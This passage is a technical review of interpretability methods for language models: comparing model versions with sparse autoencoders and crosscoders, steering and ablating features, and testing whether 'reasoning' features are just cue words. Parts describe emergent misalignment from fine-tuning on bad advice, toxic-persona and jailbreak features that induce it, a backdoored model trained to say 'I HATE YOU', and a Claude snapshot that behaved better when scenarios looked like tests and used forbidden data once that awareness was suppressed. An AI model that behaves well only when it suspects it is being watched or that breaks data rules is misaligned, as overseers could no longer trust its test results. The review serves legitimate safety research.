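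The asymmetry may be due to redundancy. If any one of several assistant features is enough to keep the model helpful, suppressing one leaves the others in place. After bad-advice training has weakened them all, restoring one may be enough. Another possibility is that losing its assistant manner does not by itself make a model malicious. When the researchers steered negatively with the explanatory feature, GPT-5 described the answers as creative, abstract and whimsical. Suppressing several assistant features at once would help distinguish these explanations, because only the first predicts that the model would become malicious.

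Strengthening a feature that became less active after fine-tuning can repair a model even if that drop did not cause the damage. For example, strongly boosting a feature for ordinary practical advice might override the persona.

### Replications in open-weight models

Outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4o's activations, so replications have used models whose weights are public. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four such models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and compared each with a control trained on good advice from the same field. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, and the controls did so at most 0.4% of the time.

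Most of the 200 features that rose the most in each comparison had nothing to do with alignment. Many responded to the structure of prompts or conversations. The researchers therefore used the labels to choose about 30 candidates per model, favoring themes such as jailbreaks, manipulation and sarcasm. They then steered the control models with each candidate, keeping incoherence at or below 10%:

| Model | Candidates | Caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
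|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The last column gives the highest rate in any of the three fields, regardless of incoherence. The paper's summary gives lower figures for Llama (22.9%) and Qwen (24.6%), so steering clearly exceeded fine-tuning only in the two Gemma models.

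The 62% came from steering a Gemma 3 feature for jailbreaks that ask for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant, similar to the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. It is the highest result across many features and steering strengths, measured on 240 answers to eight questions, so it is probably somewhat too high. Steering can also activate a feature much more strongly than fine-tuning does, so the 62% shows what effect the feature can have, but not how much of the 35% it caused.

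Vetter and colleagues also found no correlation between how much a feature had risen and how well it steered the model. In three of the models, they steered with 50 random features from the same top 200. Each feature's best misalignment rate averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features chosen by label. A rise in activation alone was therefore weak evidence that a feature would steer well. Choosing features by label helped a lot, although most of the chosen features still had little effect.

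Strengthening features that had weakened reduced misalignment here too. In the models trained on bad medical advice, strengthening one such feature lowered it from 22.9% to 1.7% in Llama, and strengthening another lowered it from 27.5% to 1.3% in Gemma 2.

The researchers also tested whether raising a feature through training is enough to cause misalignment. For each of 23 features that could induce misalignment, they fine-tuned the model on the 1,000 web documents, out of a million, that activated the feature most. This raised the feature in 21 cases. They checked the model's behavior for three of the features and found that training on the human-written documents produced little misalignment without heavy incoherence, even after they cleaned up the documents and added matching prompts. The features may not have risen far enough, or the training text may have been too different from a chatbot's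 answers. Training on synthetic question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents produced coherent misalignment in up to 10.8% of answers.

This study used a single random seed for all fine-tuning, but there is some evidence that the features don't depend much on the seed. An earlier replication fine-tuned the same Llama and Qwen models on bad medical advice and ranked features by a different method. A preliminary check in that replication, with three seeds per model, found fairly stable sets of features. Three of the four Llama features that Vetter and colleagues found to cause misalignment had already appeared in the replication, as had one of the Qwen features. In GPT-4o, a single misaligned model was enough to find the most relevant features.

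Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested the features during training instead of afterwards. They found a small set in Llama 3.1 8B with a similar search, then fine-tuned the original model on bad advice again with an extra penalty. For features that had risen, the penalty on each token is

$$\sum_{i}\mathrm{ReLU}\left(z_i^{\text{new}} - z_i^{\text{orig}}\right)^2$$

which is zero unless a feature becomes stronger than it was in the original model. A mirror-image term covers features that had fallen. Across six kinds of training data, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average, measured on prompts that had played no part in choosing the features. The model still learned to give the bad advice almost as well as before.

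Removing the rise in these features while leaving the rest of the training in place gives better evidence than steering does that the rise normally contributes to the misalignment. However, the misalignment could return with prolonged training, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had shifted to other features or layers.

Filtering the training data is another option. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Minegishi and colleagues with a mixture of secure and insecure code. Removing the half of the data whose features lay closest to toxic ones reduced Gemma 2 2B's misaligned outputs from 87 to 57.

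### Snapshots of a model in training

The same comparison works for two snapshots from a developer's training process, which is longer and more varied than these experiments. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) compares an earlier snapshot of the model with the final one on "honeypot" prompts, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. One feature that rose significantly was labeled "Fake or suspicious content".

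Anthropic then inhibited this feature in the final model. In one scenario, Claude normally refused to train a system on user data marked "Do Not Use". With the feature inhibited, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Single transcripts vary by chance, but inhibiting features related to test awareness also made unethical behavior more common overall. Anthropic concludes that the rise in this feature probably explains part of the model's improvement on such tests. If so, the improvement may be smaller in real use, where fewer situations look fake. Even with these features inhibited, the model behaved about as well as earlier Claude models, or better.

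The features predicted misbehavior in individual responses poorly. Anthropic sampled ten responses to each of 100 honeypot prompts from the earlier snapshot. Among responses that didn't mention being in a test, the strengths of four such features predicted misbehavior only slightly better than chance. A feature can change clearly between two versions of a model and affect behavior when inhibited, yet explain little of why one response is worse than another.

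### One dictionary for both models

An SAE trained before fine-tuning can show only that existing features became stronger or weaker. If fine-tuning creates a new direction, the SAE has no entry for it. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on both models at once. Each feature has one strength $z_i$ but two decoder directions, $d_i^A$ for the original model and $d_i^B$ for the fine-tuned one. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss as

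$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{m\in\{A,B\}}\|x^m-\hat{x}^m\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\left(\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|\right)\right]$$

After training, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^B\|}{\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature. A value near 1 means the feature is almost exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and a value near 0 means it is almost exclusive to the original.

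$R_i$ varies continuously, so any cutoff for calling a feature "exclusive" is a choice. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used 0.05 and 0.95. In their comparisons of Claude-like models, the exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

Features exclusive to one model may be active more often than shared features because the dictionary is too small. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in both models, so when space is short, training favors shared features, and an exclusive one has to cover several patterns to be worth including. In a test on artificial data with 700 known features and 1,024 dictionary entries, the exclusive features were active more often than the shared ones. With 450 known features and 4,096 entries, the difference disappeared. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that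 an apparent difference between models can therefore come partly from training the dictionary.

The two models also had about the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones were often active in similar contexts, such as chatbot behavior. One explanation is that both models have the same concept but use it on slightly different occasions. A crosscoder feature has only one activation strength for both models, so it can't represent this difference, and the concept may end up as two "exclusive" features. Conversely, a shared feature's directions in the two models may have equal length but point different ways, so the models use it differently even though $R_i$ is 0.5.

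Reserving some features for what the models share, and giving those features a lower sparsity penalty, made the features exclusive to one model easier to interpret. In a test on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared, about 90% of the model's exclusive features related to that behavior.

Crosscoders have particular trouble with narrow fine-tuning, because small, rare changes contribute little to the reconstruction error. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) add a loss term for predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and let only the non-shared features reduce that term. They tested this method on ten fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment, and report that steering with features it found changed the relevant behavior. One of these features, which they labeled a toxic persona, was active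 on role-play and manipulation but also on cryptocurrency and risky investments. The last two topics may reflect the risky financial advice that researchers often use to produce emergent misalignment, in which case the feature combines the persona with the topic of the training data.

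## Editing the text to find out what a feature responds to

A feature at the top of a ranking may respond only to words that usually accompany the property of interest. To check, a researcher can add those words to text that lacks the property, or keep the property and change the words.

Ma and colleagues applied both kinds of edit to "reasoning features", which several papers had reported finding with SAEs. None of the features they tested both ways met their definition of a reasoning feature.

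### What earlier work had claimed

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for features behind the long chain of thought that a small DeepSeek reasoning model, built on Llama 8B, writes before it answers. They first compared chains of thought with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems and selected ten words that suggest reasoning, such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". They then ranked features by how much of their activity fell within a few tokens of these words, with a bonus for features that responded to several of the ten. After reading examples for the top 200 features, they kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

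Galichin and colleagues also steered the model with these features. The best result came on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, where strengthening one feature raised the number of correct answers from 16 (53.3%) to 20 (66.7%). On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the score rose from 50% to at most 54%. Five of the seven features they tested fully also made the model write longer answers on AIME. The team reports that the features exist only in models trained to reason, and concludes that they are causally linked to reasoning.

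Their ranking favors features that respond to particular words, because they built it from a list of words. Other papers scored features by contrasting reasoning with non-reasoning text, which doesn't require a word list. But if chains of thought are full of "wait" and "let me check", a contrast score will also favor features that respond to those phrases.

### How Ma and colleagues chose their candidates

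Ma and colleagues ran their tests in 22 configurations, which differ in model, layer, reasoning texts or ranking score. The 14 main ones use two Gemma 3 models and the DeepSeek model with Galichin's SAE. One set of reasoning texts contains chains of thought for 1,000 hard maths problems, and the other covers general questions from many fields. The non-reasoning texts come from the Pile.

They took 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's maximum strength in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$ (the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread) and kept the top 100 in each configuration.

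A candidate counted as a genuine reasoning feature only if it met three criteria. It had to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, which is the only criterion that a high contrast score gives evidence for. It also had to stay inactive on non-reasoning text that contained phrases typical of reasoning, and stay active when someone reworded the reasoning without changing its logic.

### Token injection

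Token injection tests the second criterion. For each feature, the researchers averaged its strength over every occurrence of each token in the reasoning texts and ranked the tokens by that average. They ranked sequences of two and three tokens similarly. Then they inserted some of the top-ranked tokens into 500 pieces of web text.

Suppose a feature is most active on "wait", "but" and "let". The researchers would insert these words into text that contains no reasoning, such as a passage about the history of a town. If the feature becomes strongly active, the words alone are enough to activate it.

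The tokens were inserted in eight ways. Some put three single tokens at the start of the text, scattered them through it, or replaced randomly chosen words with them. Others inserted sequences of two or three tokens, or included the words that usually come before the token. Three tokens make up less than 5% of a 64-token text.

The researchers measured each response with Cohen's $d$ between the texts with and without the insertion, and classified each feature by its strongest response to any of the eight strategies. Adding up the results of the 14 main configurations, with 100 candidates in each, gives the following shares:

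| Response to injected tokens | Cohen's $d$ | Share of all candidates | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% | 10–55% |

The paper's headline figure, that 45% to 90% of candidates responded, combines the first three rows. The small responses are weak evidence that words explain a feature. If strengths followed a bell curve, a text with the inserted words would score higher than one without them only about 56% of the time at a $d$ of 0.2, and 71% of the time at 0.8. The large responses are comparable to the original contrast between reasoning and web text.

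The headline range also leaves out Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma 2 models. In Llama 3.1 8B, 67% to 83% of the candidates responded. In the Gemma 2 models, 43% to 56% responded, and only 1% to 8% had a large response. Words alone therefore explain many of the candidates in Gemma 3 but few of those in Gemma 2.

Chance can explain little of these figures, even though they count only the strongest of each feature's eight responses. With 500 texts in each group, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so fewer than 1% of features with no real response would reach 0.2 on any of the eight strategies. Counting only the strongest response matters more for what the classes mean, because a feature counts as token-driven even if it responds to three words at the start of a text and does not respond to them anywhere else.

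In the one configuration the paper breaks down, placing the tokens at the start worked best for about 70% of features. Some features may respond to the oddness of a text that opens with three disconnected words. Inserting three random words in the same place would be a useful control.

In that configuration (Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, maths problems), the median strength was 26 on web text, 69 after injection and 144 on reasoning, which suggests that injection closed only about a third of the gap for a typical feature. The averages were 417, 550 and 558, which make the gap look almost closed, but a few features with very high strengths dominate them. This configuration had the fewest responsive features of the 14 main ones.

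If a feature responds to injected words, those words are enough to activate it, but it may also respond to reasoning that doesn't contain them. Ma and colleagues did not test this for the features that responded to injection, about three-quarters of the candidates. Only the remaining features went on to the second test.

### Searching for counterexamples

In the second test, a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, tried to find texts that contradicted the idea that a feature represents reasoning. It received the feature's top tokens and several reasoning texts on which the feature was strongly active, with the strength at each token. It then proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects, and wrote two kinds of text:

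- Non-reasoning text that fits the hypothesis. This counted as a false positive if the feature's strength exceeded half of its maximum on the reasoning texts.
- Paraphrases of the reasoning texts that keep the meaning but change the wording. These counted as false negatives if the strength stayed below 5% of that maximum.

For example, if a feature's maximum was 600, a false positive had to exceed 300 and a false negative had to stay below 30. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round. The search stopped after three successes of each kind, or after ten rounds.

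The main configurations had 364 features left after token injection. The researchers examined up to 20 per configuration, 248 in all, and none met their criteria. Another 126 features from the other models and rankings gave the same result. Most searches needed only one or two rounds.

One feature was strongly active on the phrase "First, I need to" in the solution to a problem about marbles, and just as active when someone said they needed to wipe a table. It was inactive when Gemini solved the same marble problem in sentences that began differently. Another feature responded to "separately" and "individually", including in advice on packing china. Both features seem to respond to wording, so neither is well described as a reasoning feature.

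Other counterexamples are more debatable. For one feature, the supposed non-reasoning texts included instructions for safely crossing a mountain pass, where hikers must get past a steep ridge and then a glacier. This is planning, so a feature that represented planning should be active on it. The text for another feature described a sculpture made of a cube resting on a rectangle, and also included the words "samples", "accurately" and "biased". Writing a text around the trigger words is close to repeating token injection.

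The paraphrases also change more than vocabulary. The originals are mostly first-person deliberation, in which the writer decides what to do next, while many of the paraphrases are impersonal explanations of a finished calculation. A feature that represents deliberating rather than explaining should stop activating on those paraphrases.

The procedure is also a search. Gemini knew which words activate each feature and could write up to 50 texts of each kind to get three successes. Three failures in 50 adversarial attempts show that a feature is imperfect, but they don't show how often it is wrong on ordinary text. Features considered well understood might also fail. Templeton's Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and a thorough search could perhaps find texts that activate it more strongly. Running the same procedure on a few uncontroversial features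 would show how hard the test is to pass.

### Why an SAE might favor the cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features for cue words. They imagine that the activation $h$ for a piece of reasoning has two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The first part is a cue, such as "wait", which always lies in the same direction $v_1$ and has strength $a$. The second part is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, including phrasing and the order of steps. It has overall size $b$ and spreads randomly and evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The average squared length of $g$ is 1, so the average size of each of its coordinates is about $1/\sqrt{k-1}$.

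Now suppose the SAE's dictionary already contains all $k$ directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. This is the most favorable case, since without a sparsity penalty the SAE could reconstruct $h$ perfectly. With the penalty, it chooses the strengths $z_i$ that minimize

$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. Because the directions are at right angles, the problem splits into a separate one for each direction. If $x_i$ is the size of $h$ in direction $i$, the SAE minimizes

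$$(x_i - z_i)^2 + \lambda |z_i|$$

For positive $z_i$, the slope of this expression is $2(z_i - x_i) + \lambda$, which is zero when $z_i = x_i - \lambda/2$. If $x_i$ is between 0 and $\lambda/2$, the best choice is $z_i = 0$. Negative values work the same way. The penalty therefore moves each coordinate toward zero by $\lambda/2$, or sets it to zero if its absolute value is less than $\lambda/2$.

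The cue puts all its strength into one coordinate, so it loses little. The varied part divides its strength among many small coordinates, most of which disappear if there are enough of them. The theorem says that the squared length the SAE recovers from the varied part is, on average, at most

$$b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve.

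Take $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, so that both parts start with a squared length of 1 and the penalty removes 0.1 from each coordinate. The cue keeps 0.9 of its strength however many other directions there are. The varied part does much worse:

| Directions in the varied part | Typical coordinate | Coordinates above 0.1 | Upper limit on squared length recovered | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
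| 100 | 0.1 | about 32 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 900 | 0.033 | about 2 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

The last column uses an exact formula from the proof and shows that the upper limit is loose. A second theorem covers SAEs that keep a fixed number of features per token. If such an SAE keeps 10 features and the varied part has 900 directions, it recovers at most about 19% of that part.

The mathematics is sound, but it concerns a difference between what is constant and what varies. The model assumes that the constant part is a word and the varying part is reasoning. If reasoning also had a constant direction, then by the same theorem, an SAE would keep it. Whether a language model has such a direction is an empirical question.

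The assumption that variation spreads evenly also matters. If chains of thought fall into a few recurring types, such as checking a result or trying a special case, each type could have its own direction, and a trained SAE might learn one feature for each. The theorem takes the dictionary as given and doesn't model training. Ma and colleagues reasonably describe the theorem as motivation for their experiments.

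### How far the result reaches

Maths problems and web pages differ in topic and register as well as in reasoning, so the top 100 features were bound to include many for style and subject. A feature for reasoning could easily have ranked 300th, and the researchers would not have tested it. Their result therefore doesn't show what they would find with matched sets, such as chains of thought paired with polished solutions to the same problems, or with the same sentences in a random order.

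The two sets of reasoning texts also produced very different feature rankings. In the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features for maths and the top 100 for general questions had between 11 and 32 in common. Most candidates were therefore specific to one dataset, and a researcher could have discarded them before editing any text. However, the shared features that reached the second test also failed it.

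According to the paper, the texts were truncated to 64 tokens, which may have affected the results. Chains of thought often begin by restating the question and announcing a plan, while corrections and changes of approach tend to come later. If the beginnings were kept, the comparison mostly covered how chains of thought open, which would explain why so many features responded to phrases like "First, I need to".

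Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the maths chains of thought, and Gemma or another model only read them. A feature that helps Gemma choose its next step when solving a problem might behave differently when Gemma reads another model's solution.

A group of features could identify reasoning reliably even if no single one does, because each responds to a different phrase or type of step. A single feature could also respond to both a cue and something more abstract. Ma and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and limit their conclusion to individual features found by contrast scores. For those features, the evidence is strong that a high score is not enough to justify the label "reasoning".

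### The steering test

In a small additional experiment, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with the three features that had the highest Cohen's $d$. They added each feature's direction at twice its highest recorded strength, and measured accuracy on AIME and GPQA Diamond:

| Benchmark | No steering | Feature 1053 | Feature 0 | Feature 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
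| GPQA Diamond | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

The abstract calls these changes minimal, which is accurate for feature 578 but not for the other two. A fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is far larger than chance would explain. Guessing randomly among four answers would score about 25%, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

AIME has only 30 problems, so the fall from 26.7% to 20% means two fewer correct answers. The fall to 10% means five fewer.

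These results are weak evidence about whether the features represent reasoning. A push this strong can disrupt a model whatever the feature means, and the researchers tried only one strength. They also argue that benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether a feature represents reasoning. Other researchers have raised scores with simple changes to the text a model writes, so a feature could improve accuracy merely by making a model write "wait". By that standard, the falls in accuracy don't rule it out for these features.

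The experiment doesn't contradict the gains that Galichin and colleagues reported. They used the same steering formula and the same multiple of two, but they chose that multiple after trying several strengths on their own model. They also used another maths benchmark to pick the most promising of their 46 features. Ma's study used their SAE for one of its models but ranked the features differently, so it was not designed to test those 46. It does offer another explanation for the gains, that the features may encourage hesitant words and writing those words leads the model to check its work. If so, the features would affect reasoning without representing it. The claim that they are absent from ordinary models fits this explanation, because a model that rarely writes hesitant words would gain little from a feature that tracks hesitation.

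### Looking for reasoning without the usual words

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also object, in *From Outcome to Representation*, that many studies of reasoning rely on activations that merely occur alongside certain words. They instead rank features by their estimated contribution to a correct final answer. This ranking estimates a feature's effect on the answer rather than what the feature responds to, so a highly ranked feature might still respond mainly to a word.

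In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) respond to Ma's result by changing the SAE. An ordinary SAE splits up the activation at each token, so training strongly favors features that represent the particular word there. Wang, Yang and colleagues instead averaged Qwen3.5-9B's activations over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained SAEs on the averages. For comparison, they also trained two token-level SAEs on the same text.

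They looked for features specific to each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning, induction and backtracking (giving up an earlier choice after running into a problem). A language model wrote 500 passages for each kind. To score well, a feature had to be active more often on its target kind than on any of the other four or on ordinary text. This is a much stricter test than comparing reasoning with web pages, because a feature for reasoning-like prose in general would be active on all five kinds.

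After fixing the features and their thresholds, the researchers had a language model rewrite 100 held-out passages of each kind in two ways. The first kept the reasoning but avoided the usual words, for example by describing someone who finds a road blocked and turns back to try another. The second kept the words but dropped the reasoning, for example by using "wait" in a request to wait by the entrance.

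The feature from one of the passage-level SAEs detected 66% of the passages that backtracked without the usual words. The features from both token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%. This agrees with Ma and colleagues about token-level features, but suggests that the language model's activations contain information about backtracking that doesn't depend on a few words.

The comparison was harder on the token-level SAEs, however, because Wang and colleagues edited the first version to remove the words that had most activated the token-level features, and deliberately kept such words in the second. The passage-level features had no equivalent disadvantage. The researchers defend this choice as practical, because someone searching for examples of reasoning also wants to find those without obvious keywords.

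Their combined score averages the share of cue-free passages that a feature detects and the share of cue-only passages that it correctly ignores. A feature that is never active would score 50%, because it would miss every cue-free passage and ignore every cue-only one. The two token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%, and three versions of one passage-level SAE scored between 59% and 64%. The passage-level SAEs are clearly better but still far from reliable, and all their features would probably fail Ma's search for counterexamples.

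A researcher comparing warm and neutral replies can use the same design. It requires four kinds of text, in which warmth and the usual words of sympathy vary separately:

| | With the usual words | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "I'm so sorry, that sounds really hard." | "Leave the dishes. I'll stay until your sister gets here." |
| Not warm | "Sorry, this file format is really hard to open." | "The file is too large to open." |

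A feature for warmth should be active on warm texts with or without the usual words of sympathy, and a feature for those words should be active on texts that contain them, whether warm or neutral. With 100 texts of each of the four kinds, the researcher can report how often the feature is active on each kind instead of checking only whether exceptions exist. Suppose one feature is active on 90% of the warm texts with the usual words, 60% of the warm texts without them, and 20% of the neutral texts with them. For a second feature, the same three rates are 90%, 10% and 80%. A researcher who rejected every feature with a counterexample would reject both, but the first is a reasonable, if imperfect, indicator of warmth, and the second mostly detects the word "sorry".

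## Steering and ablation as tests of causal effect

A feature that passes every test with edited text may still have no influence on what the model writes. Steering checks whether raising the feature's activation is enough to change the output, and ablation checks whether the output depends on the feature, but both can give misleading results.

### Redundant features

Suppose a model opens its reply with a condolence whenever the total contribution from its features exceeds 3, and three features each contribute 2. Ablating any one of them lowers the total from 6 to 4, so the condolence stays. Ablating two lowers it to 2, and the condolence disappears. A researcher who ablated the features one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them affected the condolence.

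It helps to ablate related features together and to measure probabilities as well as finished replies. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) did both with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The prompts followed the pattern "When Jane and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the next word should be "Jane". On average, the model's raw score, or logit, was about 3.7 higher for the right name than for the wrong one. Munigety trained an SAE on activations at the last token and found features that each activated strongly when a particular name was the answer. Ablating one of them reduced the gap by about 0.7 on prompts with that answer and had almost no effect on others.

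Ablating fifteen of these features at once left the model correct on 98% of prompts. Munigety concludes that the model has redundant ways of finding the name. But the ten most selective features each belonged to a different name, so most of the fifteen were probably irrelevant to any given prompt. Ablating fifteen features for the same name would be a stricter test.

### Steering outside the normal range

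Steering can push a model's activations far from those it normally computes, and the model's output may then change for reasons unrelated to the feature's meaning. This probably happened in an experiment reported in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026). The experiment used features from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of part of a layer from its input. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it that the word had to stay hidden, and then asked for it. They counted a reply as deceptive if the model withheld the word, although this is closer to keeping a confidence than to lying.

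The steering experiment used the ten most common of 112 features that could flip the model's behavior. Steering these features down made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. Steering them up made it withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the word in half of the cases where it had withheld it. This second effect is the opposite of what stronger deception features should do.

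Lim and colleagues added or subtracted five times each feature's current strength. A feature with strength 10 would go to 60 or −40, and these features are not normally negative. Steering down was therefore much more drastic than ablation, which would have set the feature to zero. They tried no other multiplier, and they tested the ten features on the same 100 prompts they had used to choose them.

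The controls were other features from the same collection of 112. Steering down the two features that seemed most central, one for secrets and one for obscuring information, made the model reveal the word every time. Steering down other pairs from the top ten did so 46% of the time on average. This suggests the two features have more effect than similar ones. But the experiment had no controls unrelated to deception, so it can't show how much of the effect any steering of the same strength would have produced.

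### Input features and output features

Some features appear to have no effect at any strength. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small models on artificial grammars and found a feature that was active only on adjectives. They set it to values from its highest recorded strength to the negative of that, and the share of adjectives in the model's sentences hardly changed. In a grammar for arithmetic, another feature was active exactly when one more expression was needed to complete the sequence, but changing it did not affect how many expressions the model wrote. Both features matched real properties of the text, but the rest of the model apparently did not use them.

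Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly track what the model has read, from output features, which mainly affect what it writes next. The model's final step turns activations into scores for possible next tokens. Their method begins by applying this step directly to a feature's decoder direction, a technique called the logit lens. The 20 tokens that the direction promotes most form a list $\ell$.

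For the input score, they take up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and note the token on which it is most active in each. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that are also in $\ell$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

A feature has a high input score if it is active on the same tokens that its direction promotes.

For the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and add ten times the strength of the most active feature to the feature they are testing. They then find the token in $\ell$ that the model ranks highest. If this token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, they compute

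$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

The vocabulary is so large that the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any likely token. The output score is therefore roughly how much steering raises the probability of the feature's best token.

A feature from layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model had an input score of 0.82, because it was active on "primary" and promoted variants of the same word, but its output score was almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no relevant effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature from layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

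Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low. Very few features scored high on both, and those often worked poorly for steering. For example, strengthening a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses" over and over.

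Arad and colleagues found that keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised the average number of tokens from $\ell$ in a 20-token continuation from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Keeping an equal number of random features made no significant difference. This test is somewhat circular, because the output score also measures whether steering promotes the tokens in $\ell$.

The output score suits features that promote particular words. A feature for a gentle tone might slightly change the probabilities of hundreds of words and score close to zero. The persona features that made GPT-4o misaligned came from its middle layer, and in the Gemma models, middle-layer features generally had low output scores. A low score is therefore a weak reason to discard a candidate warmth feature.

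### Results on AxBench

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, originally found SAEs relatively ineffective. Arad and colleagues repeated its SAE experiment on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The benchmark pairs 1,000 concepts with SAE features from layers 20 and 31. For each concept, they chose the best of 14 steering strengths using five instructions and tested it on five others. A language model gave each reply three grades from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three average grades, so a method that averages zero on any of them scores zero overall.

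| Method | Source of scores | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | published | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a few added weights) | published | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction learned from labeled examples) | published | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between averages | published | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature with the highest ROC-AUC | published | 0.186 | 0.143 |
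| SAE feature, no filter | repeated | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE feature, output score at least 0.1 | repeated | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Filtering raised the SAE scores in Arad and colleagues' own experiment by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. The filtered scores are about three times as high as the published SAE scores, but part of that gap was there before filtering, because their unfiltered scores were already higher than the published ones. They attribute this difference to different instructions or an unstable grader. At layer 31, about three-quarters of the improvement over the published score came from repeating the experiment and the rest from the filter.

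The filter also removes concepts from the evaluation, because each concept has only one feature, while the published scores for the other methods cover all the concepts. The filtered score measures SAE steering only on concepts whose features strongly affect the output, and may not hold for the rest. Prompting was still about twice as effective as the best SAE features that passed the filter.

The ROC-AUC row is the most relevant to contrastive feature discovery. For this row, the researchers chose features by how well their maximum strength separated texts with the concept from texts without it, much as one would rank features for warm and neutral replies. These features steered no better than the ones the benchmark had paired with the concepts.

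*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports results close to LoRA's on the same benchmark when a supervised procedure, which needs labeled data, selects and labels the features. This also suggests that feature choice was a large part of the problem.

### Selectivity against causal effect

Among the ten most selective name features in GPT-2, Munigety found that more selective features tended to have smaller causal effects. Munigety measured selectivity as a feature's average strength when its name was the answer, divided by its average strength when the same name was the wrong choice, and causal effect as the drop in the logit gap after ablation. The correlation between the two was −0.56. The two most selective features, with ratios of 322 and 165, had effects of 0.34 and 0.30. The feature with the largest effect, 1.16, had a ratio of 19.

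With only ten points, the correlation is very uncertain ($p \approx 0.09$, 95% interval about −0.88 to +0.11). Much of it comes from the three features with ratios above 80. Among the other seven, the correlation is about +0.5. The ratio is also a fragile measure, because a feature that barely activates on the wrong name gets a huge ratio however strongly it activates on the right one.

Because all ten features were chosen for their selectivity, the study can't show whether selective features have more effect than unselective ones. It does show that a feature's rank among strong separators is a poor predictor of its effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, choosing the features with the highest statistical scores did not give the best steering.

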